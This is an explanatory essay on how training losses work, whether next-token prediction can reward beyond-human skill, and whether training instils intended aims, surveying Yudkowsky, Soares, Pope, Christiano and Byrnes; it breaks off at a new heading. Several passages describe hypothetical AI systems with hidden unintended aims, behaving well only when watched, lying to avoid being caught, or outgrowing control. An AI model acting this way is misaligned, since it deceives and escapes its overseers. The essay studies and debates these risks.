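# Training against a loss: whether it can exceed human performance, and what behaviour it leaves open

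## What a training loss is and what it measures

Developers make chat assistants, image generators and most other current AI systems by training neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often billions, called parameters. The parameters start out random, and a program repeatedly adjusts them to reduce a number called the loss, which scores the network's output on an example. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the output is a prediction of how the text continues.

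At each step of training, the program draws an example from a large collection. The network uses its current parameters to produce an output, and a formula turns that output into a loss. The program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the loss would change with each parameter. It moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, then draws another example. In practice, each step averages over a batch of examples, and a large run takes many thousands of steps.

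### The next-token loss and its floor

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 of them for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). The loss on that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −ln q(true next token | text so far)

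If the model gives the true token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The loss is 0.11 nats at a probability of 0.9 and 4.61 nats at 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of training as gradient descent on the average loss over all positions in text drawn from a corpus.

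There is a limit to how low the average can go. Suppose that in some context the source continues with token A 70% of the time and with token B 30% of the time. A model that answers 90/10 pays 0.76 nats on average. A model that answers exactly 70/30 pays 0.61, and no other answer does better. The 0.61 is the entropy of the source in that context, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The extra 0.15 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the source, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The same split holds for a whole corpus:

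expected loss = entropy of the source + divergence of the model from the source

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call the two terms irreducible and reducible loss. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that the entropy term depends only on the data, and *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) infers that no model can have a loss below this term.

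The source's entropy sets the minimum loss. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is, given the text before it, rather than the author's skill. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. If the documents in the corpus get their sums right, the answer is almost certain to be 9716, so the entropy there is close to zero. A model gets close to zero loss there only if it can multiply or has memorised the answer. The entropy is the same whether the author did the sum mentally or copied the answer from a calculator. Someone hitting keys at random shows no skill but produces text of very high entropy.

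However, the source also contains mistakes, so a model can predict the text as well as possible and still produce wrong answers. If one worked solution in twenty contains an error that nothing in the text foreshadows, the model with the lowest loss assigns a 5% probability to errors.

The floor also varies with the kind of text and how much of it the model is given. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next character of English text to estimate its entropy. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) note in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that large language models are essentially trained to do well at this game. They ran it with four open models and found that the average loss per character of web text kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Poems had a considerably higher loss per character,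 which did seem to level off.

Nobody has observed the floor directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the losses of 77 public models on web text from August 2026. They extrapolated from how loss falls with model size and estimated the floor at about 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. Among the models they tested, a group with 14 million parameters averaged 0.91 and a group with 9.7 billion averaged 0.45. The floor's position within the estimated range greatly affects how much of that 0.45 a better model could remove. We also can't tell from the loss on a single word how much of it is entropy and how much is the model's shortfall.

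### From base model to assistant

Pre-training means training on next-token loss over a very large and varied body of text, and it produces a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how a base model continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling deadline and the calendar for 2009. The output is a reasonable guess at the text of a web page, but it answers the question poorly. Tülu 3 405B, a Llama base model with further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

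The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the later stages of training post-training. Supervised fine-tuning continues to train the model on a chosen data set, usually with the same next-token loss. Reinforcement learning from human feedback raises the probability of outputs that people prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does the same for outputs that pass a factual check, mostly in mathematics and code. The Tülu 3 recipe, as Lambert describes it, used about a million examples for fine-tuning, about a million pairs of answers with one marked as preferred, and only about ten thousand prompts for the verifiable stage. Recipes have since grown longer and now use far more computation for reinforcement learning. Several developers in 2026 train about ten specialist models and then merge their skills into one model.

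### Reward on the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning replaces the loss on someone else's text with a reward, a score for a whole attempt at a task. It treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat: the situation is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the policy earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. For a language model the situation is a prompt and the action is normally a complete answer. Training then looks for parameters that maximise

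expected reward = average over prompts x of (average over the model's own answers y to x of r(x, y))

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) writes the expected reward as an average over problems of the model's average reward across attempts at each problem. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that solves one problem in 80% of its attempts and another in 20% has an expected reward of 0.5 over the two. The training program samples several attempts at each problem, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Many developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version.

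What the score measures depends on where it comes from. If training uses a fixed data set of texts, or of preferences between texts, the score covers only answers recorded before training began, not answers the model produces itself. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses reinforcement learning rather than a fixed set of preferences so that the training signal applies to the model's own attempts.

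A program can score attempts that nobody has written before, for example by running a test suite on the model's code or comparing a final answer with a known one. A reward computed this way is called a checkable reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes such rewards as reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy. That seems fair when the check captures the whole task, but less so when the tests are incomplete.

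Most of what people want from an assistant has no such check, so developers use a learned judge, a second model that outputs a score. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, used such a judge to train models on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question came with a list of weighted criteria, and the judge decided whether the answer met each one. For the medical questions, the reward was the weighted sum of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. An answer that meets a criterion worth 5, misses one worth 3 and incurs a penalty of 4 would score 1/8. Plesner and colleagues treat a perfect judge as unattainable because human and machine graders both err, so a judge's score is always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. Developers commonly combine program checks with learned judges. The *Arcee Trinity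 Large Technical Report* (2026) states a preference for program checks on tasks that have them and a learned reward model for the rest.

### What enters the average and what stays outside it

Arguments about what training can produce often confuse three things: the output that would earn the best possible score, the score that a particular training run attains, and the matters that do not affect the score. The first depends only on the loss and the text. For example, on text full of correct long multiplications, predicting the exact products gives the lowest loss, even if no existing model can calculate them.

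Whether a given model reaches the best possible loss depends on its size, its data and the computation available. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the attainable loss as the entropy floor plus the larger of two shortfalls, one that shrinks as the number of parameters grows and one that shrinks as the amount of data grows. When the parameter shortfall is larger, extra data barely lowers the loss, and vice versa. If the model, data and method are fixed, adding computation brings a run's score towards a ceiling, which may be well short of the best possible score.

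The loss depends on a model's internal workings only through the outputs they produce. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* cites Anthropic research finding that its model Claude predicts line breaks by tracking its position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space. Training scored the predictions, so any other internal method that made the same ones would have had the same loss. In pre-training, the model always predicts from the true preceding text, so the loss also does not measure how it continues after its own mistakes. Marks and colleagues report that AI assistants often express frustration or joy, and they know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage this. Training may still change such unrewarded behaviour, because the same parameters also produce the behaviour that is rewarded.

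Both objectives are averages over sampled situations. The training distribution consists of the situations that training samples and how often it samples each one. Training coverage is the extent to which that distribution includes the situations a system meets in use. The average weights each situation by its frequency, so if a situation comes up once in a million positions and the model's loss there is 10 nats too high, the average rises by 0.00001 nats. A situation that never comes up in training adds nothing to the average, however badly the model handles it.

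*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) gives some idea of how a change of distribution affects loss. It reports on image models trained on one photo collection, YFCC100M, and tested on another, ImageNet. Their loss on ImageNet fell along with their loss on YFCC100M, so the improvement carried over. But the paper interprets the level that the ImageNet loss approaches as the entropy of ImageNet plus the divergence between the two collections, and more training on YFCC100M would not remove that divergence.

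### Which humans, and at what

"Human level" can mean the performance of a typical person, of the best individual expert, or of a group working over time. Chess programs reached the first of these levels a decade or more before the second. Programs on home computers were beating most casual players by the 1980s, but no program won a match against a reigning world champion until IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997.

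The choice of task matters as much. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token in passages of web text and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, scored 56%, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. Pooling people's guesses does not seem to help much either. In an earlier study that Shlegeris and colleagues cite, 50 people together scored 28% on a podcast transcript, against 36% for GPT-2, though neither study tested a group that works together over time. Some of the gap comes from rare names or the unfamiliar way in which models split text, since it narrowed considerably on tokens that were whole words. Five hours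 is also too little practice to show what an expert could do. Shlegeris and colleagues allow that with enough practice some people may beat a model of 1.3 billion parameters, but they think it very unlikely that even the best could beat substantially larger ones.

Even so, small models did better than these ordinary players at next-token prediction, the task the models were trained on. People at the time wrote far more coherent prose than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may predict better because they have more general knowledge, and that they could do so while still planning poorly.

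This raises three questions about training against a loss. Does it keep producing skill beyond human level, and if so, for how long? What happens to behaviour it never rewards? Do the situations it samples include those a more capable system will meet?

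## The view that prediction rewards skill beyond human level and fixes little else

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that next-token training rewards skill well beyond that of the people who wrote the text, but settles very little about what the resulting system will try to do. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. They make both claims in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplement. Yudkowsky had argued for each claim earlier.

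### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The first claim is that training a model to predict human text can reward abilities beyond those of the people who wrote it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and assigning as much probability as possible to the true next word of every text on the internet. (He uses "GPT" for language models in general.) He thinks the difficulty of that task doesn't stop at the level of the smartest person who wrote any of the text, because a predictor may need abilities that the writer never used. He therefore rejects the common inference that a model trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than people because it never needs abilities they lack.

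Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its two factors. The author only had to pick two primes and multiply them, but a model predicting the line from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it. If the smaller prime comes first and has five digits, there are 8,363 candidates. A model that treats them all as equally likely has a loss of ln 8,363, or about 9.0 nats, over the digits of that prime. A model that can factor has a loss close to zero, since the product determines the answer. If the primes came before the product, the model would only have to multiply them to predict it.

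Yudkowsky's second example uses a hash function, which turns a text into a short string that is, by design, infeasible to reverse. An author can easily produce a list of hashes followed by the original texts, but a predictor would have to reverse the hashes to predict the texts. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any GPT to factor large numbers. The examples only show that reaching the lowest possible loss can require more skill than the author has.

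Ordinary writing has the same feature. Researchers run an experiment and then write down what happened, so predicting their results section means knowing how the experiment came out. A news story may report an event that nobody could have foreseen. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives an example, credited to Yudkowsky and Soares, of doctors writing case notes on a disease they don't understand. They record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A model could guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough", but to predict such notes accurately it would eventually need something like a theory of the disease.

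Yudkowsky and Soares take another example from astronomy in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page of the book's supplement. Tycho Brahe spent years in the late 1500s recording the positions of the planets. He never found the laws behind them, but Johannes Kepler later used his data to show that the orbits are ellipses. The hypothetical AI in the example is trained on texts written up to 1601 and has to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes reverses direction across the sky. Training would strengthen whatever in the model helped it predict those reversals, even though Brahe couldn't explain them.

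The motion of Mars seems a better example than hashes, because a slightly better account of how Mars moves gives slightly better predictions, so training can improve the model in small steps. Cryptographers design hash functions so that partial understanding gives no advantage. A model that could reverse them would have a lower loss, but there may be no series of small parameter changes that leads to such a model.

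Human mistakes are another example, because a predictor has to know which error a person will make, while the person just makes it. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays a particular person and guesses the mistakes that person would make, without being equally prone to them herself. His extreme example is someone who invents a series of nonsense words, the last of which is "mongo". The speaker could have said anything, so a mind that gave "mongo" a 20% probability in advance would need an extraordinarily detailed model of the speaker. Yudkowsky stresses that GPTs are not at that level.

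In another of his examples, people may spend hours or days on a text, but the model has to predict each token with a fixed amount of computation, which he puts at about 200 serial steps for GPT-4. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of the supplement, he and Soares count about 500 for Llama 3.1 405B, based on 126 layers with roughly four successive operations in each. A model in use can get around this limit by writing out intermediate reasoning and building on it, but in pre-training it can't write a draft before predicting text that someone may have spent an hour revising. The fixed number of steps therefore makes the task harder, but it also limits the skill that pre-training can produce.

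### What the argument establishes

The precise claim concerns the slope of the loss at human level. Take a model that predicts each text as well as the best human expert on its subject could. If Yudkowsky's examples are right, its loss is still above the entropy floor, and some of the excess comes from a lack of skill, so

change in expected loss per unit of added skill < 0, at the level of the best human expert

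The gradient still points towards more skill, though it may be very small because lists of factored products are rare. We also can't tell from it whether a particular model, with its own architecture, data and computing budget, will improve any further.

Yudkowsky and Soares see no theoretical obstacle to a model surpassing its teachers, but they treat whether current architectures, training processes and data are enough as a separate question. Writing in early 2025, they thought language models were "not quite there yet" and cited studies in which models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. That finding weakens the Brahe example, because it suggests that a model can learn to predict positions without finding the law. They later added a note that AIs had begun to do novel mathematical work. Experiments in which models surpass their training data, covered in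 a later section, are better evidence on this question than the thought experiments.

A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complained that nobody had given a reason to think real architectures, with realistic size and data, could predict so well. Someone replied that Yudkowsky hadn't claimed they would; he was rebutting people who said imitation makes superhuman ability impossible.

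### Objections to the predictor argument

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, accepts Yudkowsky's conclusion but rejects one step in the argument, the claim that the GPT task is harder than being an actual human, which Yudkowsky called "naked mathematical truth". Kulveit replies that human brains also minimise prediction error, on data from the senses, and that with unlimited resources this is about as hard as predicting the internet. He gives the example of a friend who analysed collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, and whose brain therefore had to model the combined results of a vast number of particle events. Astral Codex Ten similarly describes people as predictors of their next sense datum. Kulveit thinks the real differences between brains and GPTs are in their data and in how each uses its limited computation.

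His point about limits also weakens the actress example. A system with limited resources would often waste effort trying to predict random slips. The simplest way to predict a systematic error may be to run the same faulty process that produced it. The predictor would then share the author's weakness, at least while imitating the author.

Yudkowsky replied that he meant only that being human isn't enough to solve the GPT task. He agreed that a broader claim, comparing the two tasks when performed perfectly, would be false. Kulveit still saw no sensible way to rank the tasks, since people couldn't do GPT-4's task as well as GPT-4 does, and GPT-4 would fail at theirs. Neither thinks human ability limits what a model can learn from prediction.

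A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accused it of a motte-and-bailey, asserting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The title and last line make a claim about what GPTs are, but the examples only concern their training task. Yudkowsky also infers that GPTs probably don't think as humans do because their task is different and harder. The reviewer objected that the difference might support this inference, but the extra difficulty adds nothing to it. Defenders replied that calling the task harder than being human means only that it has room for better than human performance, and Yudkowsky confirmed that reading. One defender granted that the same is true of almost any task, including chess and calculating digits of pi. Read this way, the claim is correct but much more modest than the title.

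The same reviewer thought that by 2024 the limits of a model trained only to predict human text had become an academic question, because developers were also using synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

A commenter called titotal tested the argument on a hypothetical, far more advanced GPT trained on every chess game between humans and none involving computers. titotal thought it would need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict Magnus Carlsen's moves, but would still be learning to play like a human, and expected the chess program Stockfish to crush it. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If the training games name the winner before listing the moves, a user could open with "White wins" and a good enough predictor might supply superhuman play. titotal didn't rule out that such a model could beat the best human, but still saw it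 as pattern-matching on human games, a limit Stockfish doesn't have. Shlomi's reply works only if the model has learned enough to tell which unfamiliar moves would win.

Another objection in the comments draws on Yann LeCun's case against models that generate text one token at a time. Pre-training doesn't score how a model continues from its own errors, and in use one mistake, such as announcing the capture of a queen that is still on the board, can lead to more. Other commenters pointed out that users' prompts already differ from the training text, and that a reliable enough model might bring the text back towards normal. The objection disputes how much skill at prediction is worth when the model has to produce long work, not the claim about the loss.

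Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, agreed that GPTs are predictors and could become much smarter than people in the limit. He asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say, or *via* predicting it. A model asked to forecast the outcome of a news story could predict the outcome directly, or predict the words of a person reasoning through the story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts in some respects, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human steps that lead to correct conclusions. Christiano thought each method had advantages, but that copying human steps was more useful for most economically relevant tasks.

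For forecasting, the skill a model actually reaches matters more than whether that skill has a theoretical cap. A model that reasons mostly by copying human steps may be faster and more consistent than a person without having better methods. Christiano expected such copying to have little use in the limit, but he also expected AI to transform the world well before then. To show how a task's difficulty can differ from a player's skill, he described a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the time is unimpressive because random guessing does as well.

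### Why training may not install its target as an aim

The actress comparison also implies that one can portray a character skilfully without having the character's motives. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a model can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk, and they argue that it can likewise imitate friendly people without becoming friendly.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) makes the general argument that training hard on an exact loss function doesn't create a copy of that function inside the system for it to keep pursuing in new environments. Yudkowsky reasons that if a model has a false belief about the world, some of its predictions will be wrong, which raises the loss, and the next update will push against the error. But if the model has an aim its developers didn't intend, its outputs may still match the intended ones on every training example, and then no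 update will correct the aim. He also says that developers have no general method for putting a chosen inner property into a system, or for checking that it's there.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, the number of copies of an organism's genes that reach later generations, including copies carried by relatives. It produced general intelligence in humans, but people don't explicitly pursue genetic fitness. For a long time this mismatch made little practical difference. By his rough estimate, farming arrived about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human capability, and people's behaviour still served genetic fitness. That changed when a rapid burst of technology brought advances such as contraception, which lets people have sex without reproducing. He expects AI to follow a similar pattern, with aims that look right until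 its capability grows quickly.

The book's chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" makes the same argument with food. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, selection for calorie-rich food left people with a taste for sugar, fat and salt. But people often prefer ice cream to honeyed, salted bear fat, which has more calories, and some deliberately eat the sweetener sucralose. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that enjoying sweet and fatty food once led people to eat healthily, and that a small difference between what they pursued and what training favoured became large after people invented Oreos and Doritos.

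Two reviews criticise the food example. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* notes that selection favoured reproduction, not calories. In a rich country too much sugar harms health and fertility, so a calorie-free sweetener may bring people closer to what selection favoured. The *Review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* asks why AI systems should develop bizarre preferences when nearly all organisms have normal ones. People like ice cream, for example, but don't want to drink jet fuel. The second objection seems more serious because it suggests that an aim can differ from its target and still be fairly close to it.

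*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and counts humans as a success. Intelligence has enormously increased the number of copies of human genes, and the historical record contains no species that died out because it became too intelligent to reproduce. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that mismatched aims must quickly ruin the original objective, but it doesn't show that people aim for fitness, which was the original point.

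### Whether gradient training resembles evolution

The main reply to the analogy is that training a neural network is very different from natural selection. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that a generation of animals together goes through many billions of steps of learning, but what they learned is lost when they die, while differences in reproduction slightly change the mix of traits in the species. On his account, human capability jumped when culture began to carry some of that learning across generations. Gradient training does not discard learning in this way, because each step adjusts the parameters that already hold what the model has learned.

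Quintin Pope's title refers to a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it under control. He argues that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to build an inner learning process whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Very long chains of reasoning arguably come closer to this than anything in use when he wrote, although developers score their results. Pope also disputes the comparison between ancestral and modern people, because someone who loves ice cream today grew up in a world that has it, and isn't an ancestral human who finished learning and then moved to a new environment.

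The essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, and it drew several replies. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that explaining one episode in human history doesn't make evolution useless as evidence, and that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of Pope's evolutionary history misleading. Even if Pope is right about why human capability jumped, his explanation doesn't show which aims gradient training will produce.

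Yudkowsky anticipated part of this reply. In *AGI Ruin* he predicted that people would dismiss the comparison because gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck, and he warned them against ignoring the only known case in which an outer optimisation process produced general intelligence. In the book's supplement, he and Soares accept that the bottleneck matters. The human genome has to build a whole brain from about 750 megabytes of information, and genes that made people real friends were a compact way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters directly and can store huge numbers of conversational patterns, so it needs that shortcut less. They conclude that gradient descent is even less likely to produce human-like values.

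These two answers are in tension. The more gradient descent differs from natural selection, the less we can infer from the human case about how far a trained system's aims will stray. The argument that the loss can't distinguish between aims that lead to the same outputs still holds, since it doesn't depend on evolution. But it gives no estimate of how far a system's aim will be from the one developers intended.

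Experience with existing systems offers some evidence on that distance. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, the character Simplicia says that developers train deep learning systems for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for. That is a fair reply to the claim that training can't shape behaviour, but Yudkowsky's claim is about systems in circumstances unlike their training, including some that developers can't safely rehearse, which a later section discusses.

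*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests comparing training to breeding instead of natural selection. A breeder chooses which traits to encourage, looks at the results and changes course in the next generation, much as developers revise a training set or a reward. This allows far more deliberate control than natural selection does. But the breeder still judges animals mostly by their behaviour, and so could select a dog that behaves well only when its owner is present.

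## The view that imitation stops near human level and only pursuing outcomes goes further

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, is nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky about superintelligence but disagrees with him about language models. He thinks they get most of their abilities by imitating people, which also explains why they mostly behave decently. He doesn't expect imitation to take them far beyond what people already know. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues this in a dialogue with a fictional optimist. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, and by a ruthless sociopath he means a system that lies and steals whenever it's useful and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies.)

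### Two explanations for impressive feats

Suppose an AI can found a company and run it for years, or invent a new scientific paradigm, without human help. Random actions would almost never achieve either, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. Byrnes claims that only two explanations work in practice.

Byrnes calls the first consequentialism, meaning that the system searches for actions that bring about a desired future outcome. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms work this way. He expects ruthlessness by default, because the search can select any means that work. If the objective is that a person be happy, forcibly drugging the person may achieve it. If the objective is not to lie, it tends to turn into not getting caught.

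The second explanation is imitative learning, in which the system predicts what a skilled person would do in a given context and then does it. Byrnes thinks such a system wouldn't be ruthless by default, because most of the people it imitates aren't ruthless.

Commenters asked Byrnes how he knew there were only two approaches. He replied that conventional programming can also produce impressive feats, but he doesn't expect it to reach superintelligence, and he would probably have heard of any other promising approach. That is a reasonable guess about the field, but it's weak support for an argument that depends on ruling out everything else. It also doesn't rule out mixtures, such as a system that pursues outcomes with aims it learned by imitating people.

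### How much of a language model's skill comes from imitation

When the next letter in the pre-training data is "a", the update makes the model more likely to output "a" in that context. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) points out that brains have no such direct route from observation to behaviour. Someone who predicts another person's words is predicting sounds, and has to send commands to the larynx to say those words themselves. People imitate when they want to, so someone may take up skateboarding because a friend they admire does it, but avoid it if the skateboarder is someone they despise.

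Byrnes therefore rejects Yudkowsky's comparison of a language model to an actress. An actress can expect her character to say something and separately decide what to do about it, but a base model's prediction is already its output. This is a good reason to expect human-like behaviour from a base model. But it doesn't show what produces that behaviour internally, so it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point that different aims can produce the same loss.

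Byrnes puts the share of language models' competence that comes from imitation at 99%, and supports the figure with what he calls a "somewhat-made-up example". A model has to write a difficult proof. Its chance of success is 10⁻⁵⁰ with random parameters, 0.1% after pre-training, 1% after reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each halving of the odds against success counts as roughly one bit, so we can compare the stages:

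pre-training: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 bits

later training: log₂(0.3 / 10⁻³) ≈ 8 bits

Pre-training contributes about 95% of the 156 bits, which roughly matches his point. But the measure starts from random text, so many of those bits go towards producing readable mathematics. For someone who wants the proof, the last 8 bits are a large part of the skill, because they turn a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts into one that succeeds almost a third of the time.

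Byrnes also notes that later training changes the parameters much less than pre-training does, but allows that this may stop being true as developers scale up reinforcement learning. They have since scaled it up considerably. When a commenter raised this, Byrnes replied that spending more computation on reinforcement learning doesn't mean that the influence of pre-training has disappeared. He said he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pre-training, used only verifiable rewards and still got a system that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model's written reasoning stopped resembling any language and the model still wasn't ruthless. And he might be confused if models regularly found answers that had a probability like 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under the base model, however cleverly anyone sampled from it.

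### The disjunction and the sealed box

Byrnes sees two possible futures for language models. In the first, they keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation. He thinks they will then never reach superintelligence, and developers will eventually reach it with a different kind of AI that pursues outcomes. In the second, someone finds a way to take language models far beyond human data, which he thinks would require giving them the full power of consequentialism. He expects ruthless AI by default in both cases. He considers the first more likely, but says it hardly matters for his conclusion which one happens.

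The argument for both parts of this view comes from human history. People have roughly the same brains as their ancestors in Pleistocene Africa, and they invented language, science and industry without training data from outside. Byrnes imagines putting millions of language models in a sealed box with a virtual world to explore, and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks it is fundamentally impossible that language models as we know them would have made similar progress in science and technology.

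One way to try would be to leave the parameters fixed and store every discovery in the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. Byrnes thinks models handle large amounts of interrelated material badly when nothing like it was in their training data, and centuries of new science would be an extreme case. The alternative is to keep updating the parameters, which requires some way to choose which new ideas go into them.

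According to *Foom & Doom 2*, biological evolution and scientific progress both generate variations, select the ones that work, and build on those. For example, a scientist who finds a mistake can drop the belief for good, and the next edition of the textbook leaves it out. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that public AI models had no such cumulative selection.

If the models trained on whatever seemed right to them, they would also train on their mistakes, become more confident in them, and build further ideas on them. Suppose each idea depends on the one before and has a 1% chance of containing an error that nobody notices. The chance that a chain of 500 ideas is sound is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A check that catches 99 out of 100 errors raises that chance to about 95%. Byrnes thinks the models would eventually get dumber without some check of this kind.

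He argues that this check has to evaluate ideas by their results, so it works as an objective. Over the centuries, material selected by this objective comes to make up nearly all of what the models have learned. The influence of pre-training shrinks towards nothing, and he expects the human-like restraint that came with it to shrink too.

The claim that models need a check seems much better supported than the claim that they would lose restraint. A program that checks mathematical proofs can stop false theorems from accumulating, but it's not obvious that using one would make a system indifferent to people. Byrnes responds to the proof-checker example by pointing out that human mathematicians made progress for centuries without one, so the example doesn't show how models could manage in fields without such a program.

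One commenter proposed continuing to train the models' character throughout the process, and gave better than even odds that this would keep them decent. People also interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which often reinforces those values. Byrnes asked where the data for the updates would come from. He thinks advocates of this approach tend to assume someone will solve continual learning (the ability to keep learning during use) but don't work out how. He accepts that people combine the pursuit of outcomes with real concern for others, and attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. He thinks developers could probably do something similar for AI, though nobody yet knows how, and his claim is about what happens if they don't find a way.

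### Would a faithful imitator also learn?

The best objection in the comments is that people invent things, so a faithful imitator of people would too. A perfect imitation of the people of 30,000 BC, left alone for long enough, would invent writing. The commenter argued that if language models in the box would fail where people succeeded, the cause would be poor imitation of people rather than a limit on imitation itself.

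Byrnes replied that models are good at imitating "Joe today" and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but bad at imitating the change between the two. He thinks a model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people learning category theory would pick up the subject and all the common misconceptions of beginners, but not a general method of learning that it could use to invent a new field.

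Byrnes developed this reply the following month in a post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He makes a deliberately narrow point and warns readers not to conclude that language models can't reach superintelligence. His example is a model trained to imitate a program that is learning an Atari game from scratch. The program improves by changing its parameters over a million steps. The imitator's parameters are fixed once its own training ends, so it would have to reproduce all that learning in its temporary internal activity, which Byrnes thinks is impossible.

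Byrnes suggests a test with linear algebra. Researchers would train a model on text with everything related to the subject removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask it to solve problems that go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail, because the concepts build on one another, as eigenvectors do on matrices, and a model's layers allow only a limited number of steps per token. A student would take weeks, but her brain would change as she studied, so a page that made no sense in the first week would make sense later. Nobody had run the experiment when he proposed it.

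Commenters on the post pointed out that written notes would let a model get around the limit on steps. Byrnes replied that the notes are just more textbook material, and the model still has only one pass through its layers to understand them before writing the next token. His opponent answered that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, though probably inefficiently. This seems possible, but neither side had evidence to settle it.

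Another commenter thought the limit Byrnes attributed to imitation came from the architecture instead. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have a fixed depth, which limits them whether they learn by imitation or by reinforcement. A network that carried more of its internal state forward from one token to the next might learn over long periods, even if it were trained purely by imitation. If this is right, the first half of the disjunction, that imitation stops near human level, depends on an architecture that developers could change.

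A commenter also cited a study in which a model trained on another program's learning history seemed to learn new tasks without changing its parameters. Byrnes asked for a stricter test, in which the recording stops while the teacher is still mediocre, to see whether the imitator goes on to surpass it. An imitator that only reaches the teacher's final score sooner may have learned the answers rather than how to learn. The commenter had thought one of the study's graphs showed such a result, but conceded he had misread the graph.

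Others in the field also see continual learning as a serious gap. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem", and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful.

### Two allied positions on the limits of human data

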